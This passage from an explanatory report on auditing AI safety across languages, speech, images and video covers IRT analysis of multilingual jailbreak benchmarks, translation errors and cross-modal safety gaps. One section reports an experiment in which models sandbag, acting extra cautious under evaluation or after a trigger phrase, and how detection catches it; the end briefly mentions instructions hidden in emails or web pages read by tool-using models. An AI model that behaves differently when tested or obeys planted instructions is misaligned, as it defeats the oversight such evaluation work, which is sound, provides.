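| τ | The extra hardness of this prompt in that language, beyond γ | 1.2 |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there, and the chance of a safe response is σ(3) = 95%. In the other language it is σ(3 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 1.2) = σ(1.2) = 77%, so the chance of an unsafe response rises from 5% to 23%. Setting τ to zero would raise the safe rate to 92%, while setting either δ or γ alone to zero would raise it only to 82%. In this case the auditor should check the prompt before attributing the gap to the model or the language.

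Exam designers call an effect like τ differential item functioning. They use it to find questions that are unfair to one group of students.

### Why the estimates need anchor prompts

Suppose every prompt is one unit harder in Swahili than in English. Swahili could be harder in general (γ = 1, with every τ at 0), or each prompt could have its own problem in Swahili (γ = 0, with every τ at 1). Both explanations fit the data equally well.

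Researchers can separate τ from γ with anchor prompts, which they assume have no language-specific problem and therefore a τ close to zero. If the anchors are also one unit harder in Swahili, the change comes from γ.

To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts that models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these carry little information. They then kept the 40 prompts whose behaviour changed least between English and the other languages. A standard method that looks for prompts with no change in any language had found none.

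The procedure is somewhat circular, since finding good anchors requires a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to provide. The researchers therefore tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had changed. When half the prompts had changed, with equal numbers becoming harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the changed prompts had become harder, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture like the one in the real data, 27% were bad. The method could therefore fail badly on a test whose translator had softened most of the prompts, because it would count the shift as an effect of the language.

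Anchors also can't separate γ from δ, because adding 0.2 to a language's γ and to every model's δ in that language leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons between models' δ values are therefore more trustworthy than the values themselves.

### What the 61 configurations showed

The study used MultiJail's 315 prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. It tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

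GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of them and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels on 93% and 97%. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but for the other languages they used Google Translate.

Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. The rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The finding covers far fewer than 22 models, because the Grok configurations come from four models and the DeepSeek ones from one. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. Grok's average rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was much larger in the versions that answer without extended reasoning (35.4% against 18.8%) than in those that reason first (10.0% against 6.8%).

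The result doesn't depend on using English as the reference. When the researchers refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference, between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English. They also found 22 such configurations, out of 53, on a different set of prompts from XSafety. However, eight of the Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight GPT ones joined it, so whether a model is least safe in English evidently depends partly on the prompts.

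Grok might have looked safer in other languages because it failed to understand the requests. To check, the researchers used a small GPT model to look for signs that Grok hadn't understood, such as a reply asking for a translation. It found them in about 2.2% of Grok's responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding those responses raised the share of unsafe responses in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six percentage points below English. The check didn't look for replies that were harmless only because Grok lacked the skill to produce a harmful one.

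Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. Among non-anchor prompts, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for each language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Responses to the same prompt also varied more from run to run in low-resource languages.

Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, especially theft. But the theft result depends heavily on one prompt, about starting a car without its key, which also has a translation problem. That prompt, in seven languages, accounts for at least seven of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without those seven entries, theft's average τ falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination.

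### Whether translation is the main cause

Marx and Dunaiski concluded from their multi-turn attacks that translation quality is critical, but Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly matters on average. Automatic quality scores had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so translation quality accounts for about 1% (0.10 squared) of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. Native speakers' ratings of 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts had almost no correlation with τ.

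Poor translation can seriously distort the results for a few prompts even if it explains little of the overall variation. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to account for much of that variation. But those prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the well-translated ones. Six severe mistranslations were among the 50 most extreme prompts, compared with about two expected by chance.

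In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" was mistranslated as "warm a car", and the grader marked 57% of the responses unsafe. In another prompt, illegal drugs were mistranslated as medicines. In such cases, part of the measured gap probably comes from errors in the test.

The 1% figure comes from datasets that people had translated or proofread. Serious errors may be much more common in unchecked machine translations, so a tester who plans to use them shouldn't rely on that figure. Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, used a similar method on MMLU-ProX, the multilingual knowledge test, and found likely translation errors in all 28 of its non-English languages. Simpler methods based on accuracy had found them mostly in a few languages.

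Cultural differences may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. This proportion is hard to interpret without the same judgements for prompts with normal τ values.

An auditor should therefore not assume that translation explains a whole language's gap, but should check it first when an individual prompt gives extreme results. Model M gave harmful responses to 18 of its 200 Hindi prompts. Suppose the auditor sends the same 200 prompts to ten other models, and most of those models also fail on 12 of the 18 but handle the English versions safely. A Hindi speaker should reread those 12 prompts and their responses first. The other six failures look more like a weakness of Model M.

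### Whether safety is one trait or several

The equation gives each model a single θ, which assumes that a model robust against one type of harm is robust against the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain why some results rise and fall together. On MultiJail, the main trait accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next one. On XSafety the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' cut-off of 3.

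*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, found that several traits explain how models differ on safety benchmarks. The researchers collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 prompts in eight benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. A single trait fitted the data poorly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three traits explained 77%.

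| Trait | Benchmarks | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. MultiJail contains requests meant to be harmful, so it can show that refusing such requests is mostly one trait, but it doesn't measure truthfulness or over-refusal. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

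The case for exactly three traits is weaker. The three groups match the three grading methods, so the grading may have created some of the structure. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they fall into different groups. Regrading all the responses with one method would show how much of the pattern remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two traits and three from their data. They also say their names for the traits are summaries, not established concepts.

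Auditors should score refusal of harmful requests separately from over-refusal, which is refusal of harmless ones. Suppose one version of Model M refuses 80% of harmful Hindi requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, and the next refuses 95% and answers 75%. Both average 85%, but a hospital that switched to the newer version would notice that refusals of harmless requests had risen from 10% to 25%.

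The study also used IRT to shorten tests by choosing each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. With about ten prompts, these adaptive tests estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Ten prompts are also far too few to show that a rate is below 2%.

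A fitted IRT model can also show when a result doesn't reflect a model's normal behaviour. The researchers instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, a simple form of sandbagging (behaving differently under evaluation). Some models were extra cautious only on their weakest type of harm, or only after a trigger phrase. This produced odd patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, and the method flagged 90% and 97% of these runs respectively, with a 10% false-alarm rate. When models were more cautious about everything, the method flagged only 35% of runs, but comparing each model's score with its earlier one caught 84%. A model trained to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

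An auditor who has kept last year's responses can use the same comparison to check whether a provider is now running a different model under the same name. The check needs few prompts, since a 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of all pairs of models on at least one benchmark.

### Failing to recognise harm or failing to act on it

If a model answers a dangerous request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the danger, or detected it but still not refused. The two failures look the same in the model's output. Two studies from 2026 examined models' internals to distinguish them.

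Aziz and colleagues examined the activations of three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a "harmfulness direction", and a new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

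They then checked whether the score still worked in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In most of the languages the AUC was above 0.85, even where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but harmful prompts in these languages scored lower than in high-resource ones, and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

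The researchers also changed the activations to test whether this would change the model's behaviour. They trained a small classifier to spot harmful prompts, tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, and strengthened the signal whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusals of harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

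The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the method had strengthened the signal. Llama's failures were evenly split between the two.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, pairs literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers adapted to local culture. They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English reappears in each language. For nearly every combination of model and language, less than 10% reappeared, and in Hausa the figure was close to zero or negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

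Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, which seems to agree with the first study. Their evidence for the encoding is that literal and localised prompts look almost identical inside the models. But this shows only that a model treats two wordings of a request alike, not that it recognises either as harmful. Subtracting the same harmless average from both sets of prompts also makes them look more alike.

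The measurements are compatible because a weak signal can still be consistent. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart on average in English but only 1 unit apart in Swahili, so Swahili retains 10% of the signal. If individual Swahili prompts typically vary by half a unit around their group's average, the AUC is still 0.92.

This doesn't account for the negative values. Amharic in Llama retained −7%, so harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The two studies used different prompts and measured Llama at different depths, and Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. The models also split Amharic text into many small fragments, which can distort the measurements.

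The first study is stronger evidence about causes because changing the signal in its experiments changed refusals. The second is, by its own account, correlational, but it covers two languages that the first leaves out. For models of this size, failure to act explains many low-resource failures, but not all. This may not hold for much larger models.

An outside auditor usually can't see a model's activations. As a rough substitute, the auditor can ask the model, in Swahili, to label each request as harmful or harmless, then compare the labels with the model's refusals. If the model labels 95% of harmful requests correctly but refuses only half of them, failure to recognise harm is unlikely to be the main problem.

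### How well results carry over to a new language

Zhang and colleagues tested their equation's forecasts by hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest. The AUC in the table is the chance that a safe response had a higher predicted probability of safety than an unsafe one.

| Hidden results | AUC of the IRT model | AUC of the best simple method tested |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.939 | 0.894 (the prompt's average in that language) |
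| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.701 (the model's average in other languages) |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863 (the prompt's average in that language for other families) |

The forecast for a hidden language is good, but the comparison makes it look better than it should, because none of the simple methods used the obvious predictor, a prompt's average across the other nine languages. Including τ, the problem specific to a prompt in a given language, made no difference to the forecast because τ can't be estimated without data from that language. The language and the type of harm together explain only 8% of the variation in τ.

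For a new model family, looking up how other models had handled the same prompt in the same language worked better than item response theory (IRT). IRT can't estimate the new family's ability parameter, θ, without results from that family.

A high AUC also doesn't mean that the predicted rate is right, because AUC only measures whether the forecast puts responses in the right order. Suppose the forecast for Model M in Lao gives every prompt about a 98% chance of a safe response, but Lao is two units harder than assumed. The order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, but a prompt with a predicted unsafe rate of 2% has a true rate of 13%. An auditor could predict very well which Lao prompts are riskiest and still be badly wrong about whether the model meets its limit.

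Forecasts also assume that a prompt keeps its properties in translation. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which uses IRT to compare cultural knowledge across languages, explicitly assumes that a translated question is equally hard in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested such assumptions in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026). They fitted IRT separately for each language, using about 100 models' answers to a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven.

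The order of questions by difficulty was moderately stable across languages, scoring 0.54 for mathematics on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). Agreement was much higher between some pairs, such as German and Russian, than others, such as French and Telugu. The α in the equation, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, was far less stable, at 0.19. The equation used for the 61 configurations gives each prompt one α for all languages, so this finding counts against it.

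After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the knowledge questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on the knowledge test, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics test, at 63%. Science questions were more stable than questions about the humanities, business or society. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters and the tests measured ability, so the percentages may not apply to safety prompts. But safety prompts depend on tone, slang and local law, which seem more likely than arithmetic to change in translation.

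Lior and colleagues deal with part of this problem by letting a question's difficulty vary by language and by separating the effect of its content from that of the language. Across 25 models and 29 languages, their method predicted missing results for individual combinations of question, model and language with 11% to 16% less error than the best accuracy-based alternative. This is good evidence that the method can fill in missing results for a partly tested language, but weaker evidence that it can predict performance in a language with no results.

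### When to infer and when to test

| Decision | Is a prediction enough? |
|---|---|
| Which untested languages to test first | Yes |
| Which prompts to send first in a new language | Yes |
| How a model would respond to a few unsent prompts in a language with many results | Usually, if the auditor labels the results as estimates |
| Whether the unsafe-response rate in an untested language is below the limit | No |
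| Whether a model from a new family behaves like earlier ones | No |

For the first decision, the auditor can use facts about the language itself. Guo and Sasano, of Nagoya University, found that a language's grammatical distance from English and the amount of text available in it together help predict how well six recent models perform in it. This forecast of ability can't also serve as a forecast of safety, because safety doesn't follow ability closely enough, as Grok's results in English show.

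Results from one low-resource language can carry over to another, but how well depends on the model. When Aziz and colleagues tuned their classifier of harmful prompts on one such language and applied it to others, its accuracy score on Gemma was 0.91 for both the tuning language and the others. On Llama, it fell from 0.80 to 0.63. Tuning the classifier only on high-resource languages improved refusals in Qwen and Gemma but made Llama's refusals worse than with no intervention.

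A developer can test its forecasts by hiding each tested language's result in turn and predicting it from the others. Suppose Model M has been tested in five languages, and its unsafe-response rate is 1% in every language except Hindi. A simple forecast for Hindi would be about 1%, but the measured rate is 9%. With an error that large on a tested language, the developer can't use the same method to place untested languages such as Korean or Swahili in the safe envelope.

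IRT also needs results from many models on the same prompts, so a developer with data on Model M alone can't fit the equation. The developer could run Model M on MultiJail's prompts and compare it with the published results for the 61 configurations, but those results don't cover Hindi or most of Model M's other undocumented conditions. For Hindi, the developer would also have to pay to run other companies' models. Once the prompts exist in Hindi and a Hindi speaker has checked them, measuring Model M's rate directly may well be cheaper.

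## Testing images, speech and video

Model M's 9% rate in Hindi comes from typed requests, but the hospital's patients will speak. Whether a text result holds for speech, images or video depends partly on how those inputs reach the model.

### How each input reaches the model

A model that accepts images usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a connector, which passes them to a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a small network that converts the encoder's output piece by piece into the form the language model uses for words. InstructBLIP's connector first condenses the picture into a short summary. In IDEFICS, the language model takes in information from the picture while it processes the text.

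Because the same language model handles text and images, safety training on text may also change how it responds to pictures. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Modality to Forget Them All* by training models to stop giving harmful answers, using either text or images. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful image inputs after text-only training, and to 13.9% of harmful text inputs after image-only training. How much of the protection carried over depended heavily on the connector, and it often failed when the harmful words were written inside an image. The models tested are small and old.

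Speech can reach a model in two ways. In one design, a separate program transcribes the speech and a text model answers the transcript. The system then has the text model's safeguards, plus whatever errors the transcription adds. If *e* is the share of requests that the program transcribes wrongly, *u*₁ the unsafe-response rate on correct transcripts and *u*₂ the rate on wrong ones, the overall rate is

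u = (1 − e) × u₁ + e × u₂.

Suppose Model M works this way and the program mistranscribes 10% of Hindi requests. If the model gives a harmful response to 3% of the mistranscribed requests, the overall rate is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 3% = 8.4%, slightly below the 9% for typed Hindi. If the errors tend to replace a dangerous word with a harmless one, the model may answer more of the mistranscribed requests. If it gives a harmful response to 20% of them, the overall rate rises to 10.1%. Transcription errors can also make a harmless question look dangerous, which increases over-refusal.

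In the other design, an audio encoder passes the sound directly to the language model, much as an image encoder does with a picture. The model can then respond to tone, age and background noise, which a plain transcript leaves out. But its safety training on text may not apply fully to sound.

Video usually reaches a model as a series of still frames, with the soundtrack encoded or transcribed separately, or ignored. A system that takes one frame every two seconds has a 25% chance of capturing something visible for half a second. Testers should therefore vary how long dangerous content stays on screen, and include some videos where the danger is evident only from the sound.

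### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | A request for a scam message, typed and then spoken | Do the text safeguards work on this input? |
| Combination | "Should I pack this?" with a photograph of an e-cigarette, for a trip to Singapore | Does the model notice a danger that neither part reveals alone? |
| Output | A request for a picture or voice imitating a real person | Is the generated picture or sound itself harmful? |

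A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so an auditor who finds an image or speech safety score in a system card should check which kind produced it. Model M's developer tested images with English questions. If those questions were openly dangerous, a 1% unsafe-response rate would show that the model refuses explicit requests when a picture is attached, but not whether it notices the e-cigarette. The auditor should also check the language of the question and of any writing in the picture, and whether the developer tested the same requests as plain text.

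### Holding the request constant

Testers can measure the effect of modality alone by sending the same request in two modalities and changing nothing else. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) does this with unsafe requests in 14 categories, presenting each request as text and as synthetic speech with consistent loudness and sound quality. Before scoring safety, the researchers check that the model understood the request. They count an answer as unsafe if it gives a warning and then provides usable harmful help.

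Here are invented results for 200 Hindi requests that an auditor sent to Model M in both forms.

| | Unsafe when spoken | Safe when spoken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe when typed | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Safe when typed | 16 | 166 | 182 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The rate rises from 9% in text to 15% in speech. The evidence for a difference comes from the 20 requests whose outcomes differed between the two forms, of which 16 were unsafe only when spoken. If modality made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. Matching also reduces the number of requests needed to detect a difference of this size with 80% power, from about 456 unrelated requests in each form to about 215 requests tested in both.

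The auditor can then transcribe the recordings automatically and send the transcripts to the model. If the rate on the transcripts is also about 15%, the likely cause is something the transcription lost or changed. If it falls back to 9%, the transcripts are good enough and the weakness is probably in how the model processes sound.

Synthetic voices make matching easier, since the tester can change a speaker's age or accent without changing the words. They seem adequate for some purposes. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced synthetic speech with recordings by three people in four safety and privacy tests, and the average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. However, it discarded any synthetic clip in which a transcription program got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 6.8% of the Indian English clips and 9.2% of the African English ones, compared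 with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. The filter helps show that a failure isn't due to unclear audio, but it removes some of the speech that would be hardest for a real system. A hospital should report results with and without unclear recordings.

### When the harm is in the words

VoxSafeBench covers 22 tasks in English and Chinese, with mixed results for explicit requests. Models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text when the requests used no tricks to get past the safeguards. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on four measures.

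| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful English requests refused | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Neutral answers when comparing two equally competent people, in English | 69.3% | 53.2% |
| Passwords, account numbers and similar details disclosed | 23.9% | 77.7% |
| Other private information disclosed | 8.0% | 37.3% |

The model refused more often in speech but protected private information much less well, which a developer that tested only refusals would have missed. A response fails the test if it repeats a credential that the user has just supplied. Reading a number back to a telephone caller is sometimes useful, so the 77.7% figure may overstate the harm. But that doesn't explain the difference from text, because the requests were the same.

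Guard models offer another way to study whether safety training carries over from one modality to another. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on text, images, video and audio, then repeated the training, leaving out one modality each time. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average for the 7-billion-parameter base model before any guard training, calculated from the paper's other results.

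| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out of training | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 66.6 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 54.8 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered the guard's score by at most 3.4 points, and the guard still did much better than the base model. This is good evidence that learning to recognise harm in some modalities helps in others. The text row may contain accuracy figures by mistake, because the fully trained 7-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0% on text. The drop is small either way.

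Audio is clearly the weakest modality, but the published averages don't reflect this. Zhu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 81.8 and 79.4, which match the averages for text, image and video alone. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8.

The audio score combines two very different results. The fully trained guard scored 87.8 on written prompts that a program had read aloud, but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. Leaving text out of training lowered the score on the read-aloud prompts, so the guard seems to apply what it learned from text to speech that closely resembles text. This is only weak evidence that it would work on ordinary conversation.

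### When the words are harmless

Safeguards work less well when the danger is in an image or voice than when it is in text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-modal safety drift" for cases in which an image makes a harmless-looking question dangerous. In the paper's pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the danger and 53.3% when the image did.

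They also tested models on HoliSafe, a benchmark that covers different combinations of harmful and harmless inputs. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced an unsafe response.

| Model | Harmless text, harmless image | Harmless text, harmful image | Harmful text, harmless image | Harmful text, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7 | 92.5 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.2 | 96.7 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
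| InternVL2-8B | 79.5 | 92.2 | 52.7 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1 | 99.8 | 79.6 | 75.7 |

All four models did worse when the text was harmless. But the columns contain different requests, so the table is weaker evidence than a matched test. The table also shows that the pilot's 98.3% is a best case, since the same Qwen model often failed on explicitly harmful text here. Qwen's failure rate on harmless text with a harmful image ranged from 28.6% to 92.5%, depending on which of four benchmarks was used.

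To find out why Qwen failed, Xiao and colleagues read 200 of its unsafe responses. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture. For instance, it explained how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", although the picture suggested the friend couldn't use both. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but raised no concern about it.

They then added a signal to the model's activations, derived from how it processes harmful text. On one combination test, this reduced Qwen's unsafe responses from 46.7% to 19.8% and raised responses that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not simply refusing everything. The safety behaviour learned from text was evidently still available, but these pictures did not trigger it. Aziz and colleagues found something similar for low-resource languages.

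Speech has the same problem. In some VoxSafeBench tasks, the words are harmless but the speaker is a child, sounds impaired, or has a child nearby. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill. The first figure in each cell below is how often the model identified the speaker or listener when asked directly, and the second is how often its ordinary answer took that into account.

| Model | Child speaking | Impaired speaker | Child nearby |
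|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% / 0.5% | 61.2% / 12.6% | 91.5% / 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% / 0.0% | 92.8% / 2.7% | 39.1% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% / 39.5% | 92.5% / 76.1% | 84.5% / 42.5% |

Qwen3-Omni could usually tell that a child was speaking but almost never changed its answer. When Wang and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro in writing that the speaker was a child, its score rose from 39.5% to 85.0%. Both models therefore had much of the ability they needed but didn't use it.

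The scoring is strict in that a cautious answer counts only if it mentions the speaker or surroundings. But the models' instructions warned them that voices and background sounds might matter, and they might do worse without that warning.

A system that transcribes speech first would probably fail many of these tests, because a plain transcript doesn't show that the speaker is a child. The developer could have another program add that information in writing. The result for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that this would help if the program judges age accurately. Mistaking an adult for a child would cause over-refusal.

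*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), however, presented the same risks in pictures or in written descriptions during multi-turn conversations, and the stronger models it tested were more sensitive to danger shown in a picture. The comparison included Claude Opus 4.5, while the models in Xiao and colleagues' study had at most 32 billion parameters. Cross-modal drift may therefore be less of a problem in larger models, though the two studies also used different requests and scoring.

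These results support using text tests to predict whether a model will refuse an explicit request in speech or with an image, but the prediction still needs a matched check. A model that refuses almost every dangerous request in text may still miss a danger that only the picture or the voice reveals, so developers should test for that separately.

### Video and generated output

Zhu and colleagues tested video with two benchmarks in which a model labels videos as safe or unsafe. On SafeWatch-Bench, published in 2025, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 84.2 and the 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard had 90.9. On SafeSora, which comes from research on generating video from text, GPT-4o scored 49.9 and OmniGuard scored 71.8. An auditor who relied on SafeWatch-Bench alone would greatly overestimate how well GPT-4o recognises unsafe video in general.

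Good results on text, images, video and audio separately are not enough to show that a guard can handle them together. Video-SafetyBench, another 2025 benchmark, pairs videos with written questions. When Zhu and colleagues trained a guard only on safe-or-unsafe labels, it improved on each type of input separately but became less accurate on Video-SafetyBench. A version that also learned from written explanations improved on both the separate inputs and Video-SafetyBench.

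Graders have to examine generated pictures and voices directly, because a transcript won't show, for example, that a voice imitates a real person. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also tested the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. It found relatively strong safeguards in regulated categories of harmful imagery, but the generators remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks and ambiguous requests. Testing with only plainly worded requests would miss much of this weakness.

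Model M produces only text, so the hospital's telephone line also needs a program to read its answers aloud. Tests of Model M don't cover that program. If the program makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty", a correct answer about a dose could become dangerous. The hospital should have Hindi speakers listen to a sample of answers over an ordinary telephone, especially answers that contain numbers or drug names.

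### Language and modality together

MLCommons is working on a benchmark that combines language, culture and images. Its released AILuminate safety benchmark covers text in English, French and Chinese, while its image tests are only in English, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons describes a multilingual and multimodal version as research in progress, and planned a first release for the summer, according to its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026).

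*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the project's first results. It describes 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in eight languages. Each prompt combines a harmless sentence with a harmless image. Local teams devised the situations and wrote them in English, and native speakers translated them.

The benchmark scores safety and cultural appropriateness separately. For instance, giving someone a clock is physically safe, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds like one for attending a funeral. A model that encourages the gift without mentioning this would pass on safety and fail on appropriateness.

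Parrish and colleagues tested three unnamed open-weight models, of which Model C is the smallest. The table shows some of the safety scores as percentages. Higher scores mean more violations.

| Country and language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, English | 16 | 3 | 17 |
| India, Hindi | 7 | 0 | 46 |
| India, Tamil | 17 | 13 | 55 |
| Singapore, English | 20 | 3 | 24 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 14 | 19 | 64 |
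| Bangladesh, English | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 18 | 5 | 62 |

Model C did far worse in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali than in English, and Models A and B also scored lower in Hindi than in English. However, many of the scores correspond to fractions such as 1/30, so each probably comes from only a few dozen responses, and differences of a few points mean little.

The automatic grader is a bigger problem because, for models with few violations, it missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found. If it misses 65% and never raises a false alarm, Model A's measured rate of 7% in Hindi corresponds to a true rate of about 20%. Parrish and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that the grader can't replace people who know the culture.

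Weak ability probably explains some of the failures too. In the Indian data, 29.0% of responses in Hindi and Tamil were badly ungrammatical, compared with 1.7% in English, and 43.9% misidentified the image or got a fact wrong, compared with 23.6% in English. An auditor should therefore ask the model to identify the object in each picture before attributing a failure to its safeguards.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* contains image and text pairs in ten languages, including pictures of text. It separates cases where the image carries most of the risk from cases where the text does. Putting a request inside an image can weaken refusals, especially in languages with less text available, such as Slovenian. A tester should compare the same Hindi sentence as typed text and as a photograph, and check that the model can read the photograph.

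In speech, VoxSafeBench shows that language can affect whether a model discloses private information, even when the model recognises it as private. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 72.5% of the private information in varied Chinese recordings, but disclosed it in 68.0% of the matching requests. The disclosure rate in English was 22.3%.

| Benchmark | Input | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Jailbreak | Text, with or without images | English |
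| Pluralis v0.1 | Text with images | 8 |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | Text with images, including writing in images | 10 |
| VoxSafeBench | Text and speech | English, Chinese |

None of these four would show whether Model M refuses dangerous requests in spoken Hindi or Swahili, or how it responds to a video with Hindi speech. To test its telephone line, the hospital could have Hindi speakers of different ages and regions record the developer's 200 typed requests over ordinary telephones. It could also add harmless medical questions from callers who sound like children, or with other people audible nearby, and check whether the answers change when they should.

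## Testing specialist domains and tool use

The hospital's telephone line will have to answer medical questions, and the hospital also wants it to look up appointments and send messages. Model M's developer measured refusals only in ordinary conversation, which is weak evidence of how the model will handle medical questions or use tools.

In medicine, law and finance, much of the danger comes from wrong answers to honest questions. A parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a child should get an answer, so a test of refusals can't detect a wrong dose. In security work, an attacker and a company's own tester may send the same request, and a model that refuses both is useless to the tester. A model with tools can also cause harm through its actions, such as sending a patient's record to the wrong person. The emails, files and web pages it reads may contain instructions from someone other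 than the user.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can measure the effect of tools by sending each harmful request in three ways: as a chat question, as the same question with a list of tools the model doesn't need, and as a task to carry out with tools. In the third case, for example, a question about how to get a neighbour's appointment history becomes an instruction to fetch it. The table gives invented results for Model M.

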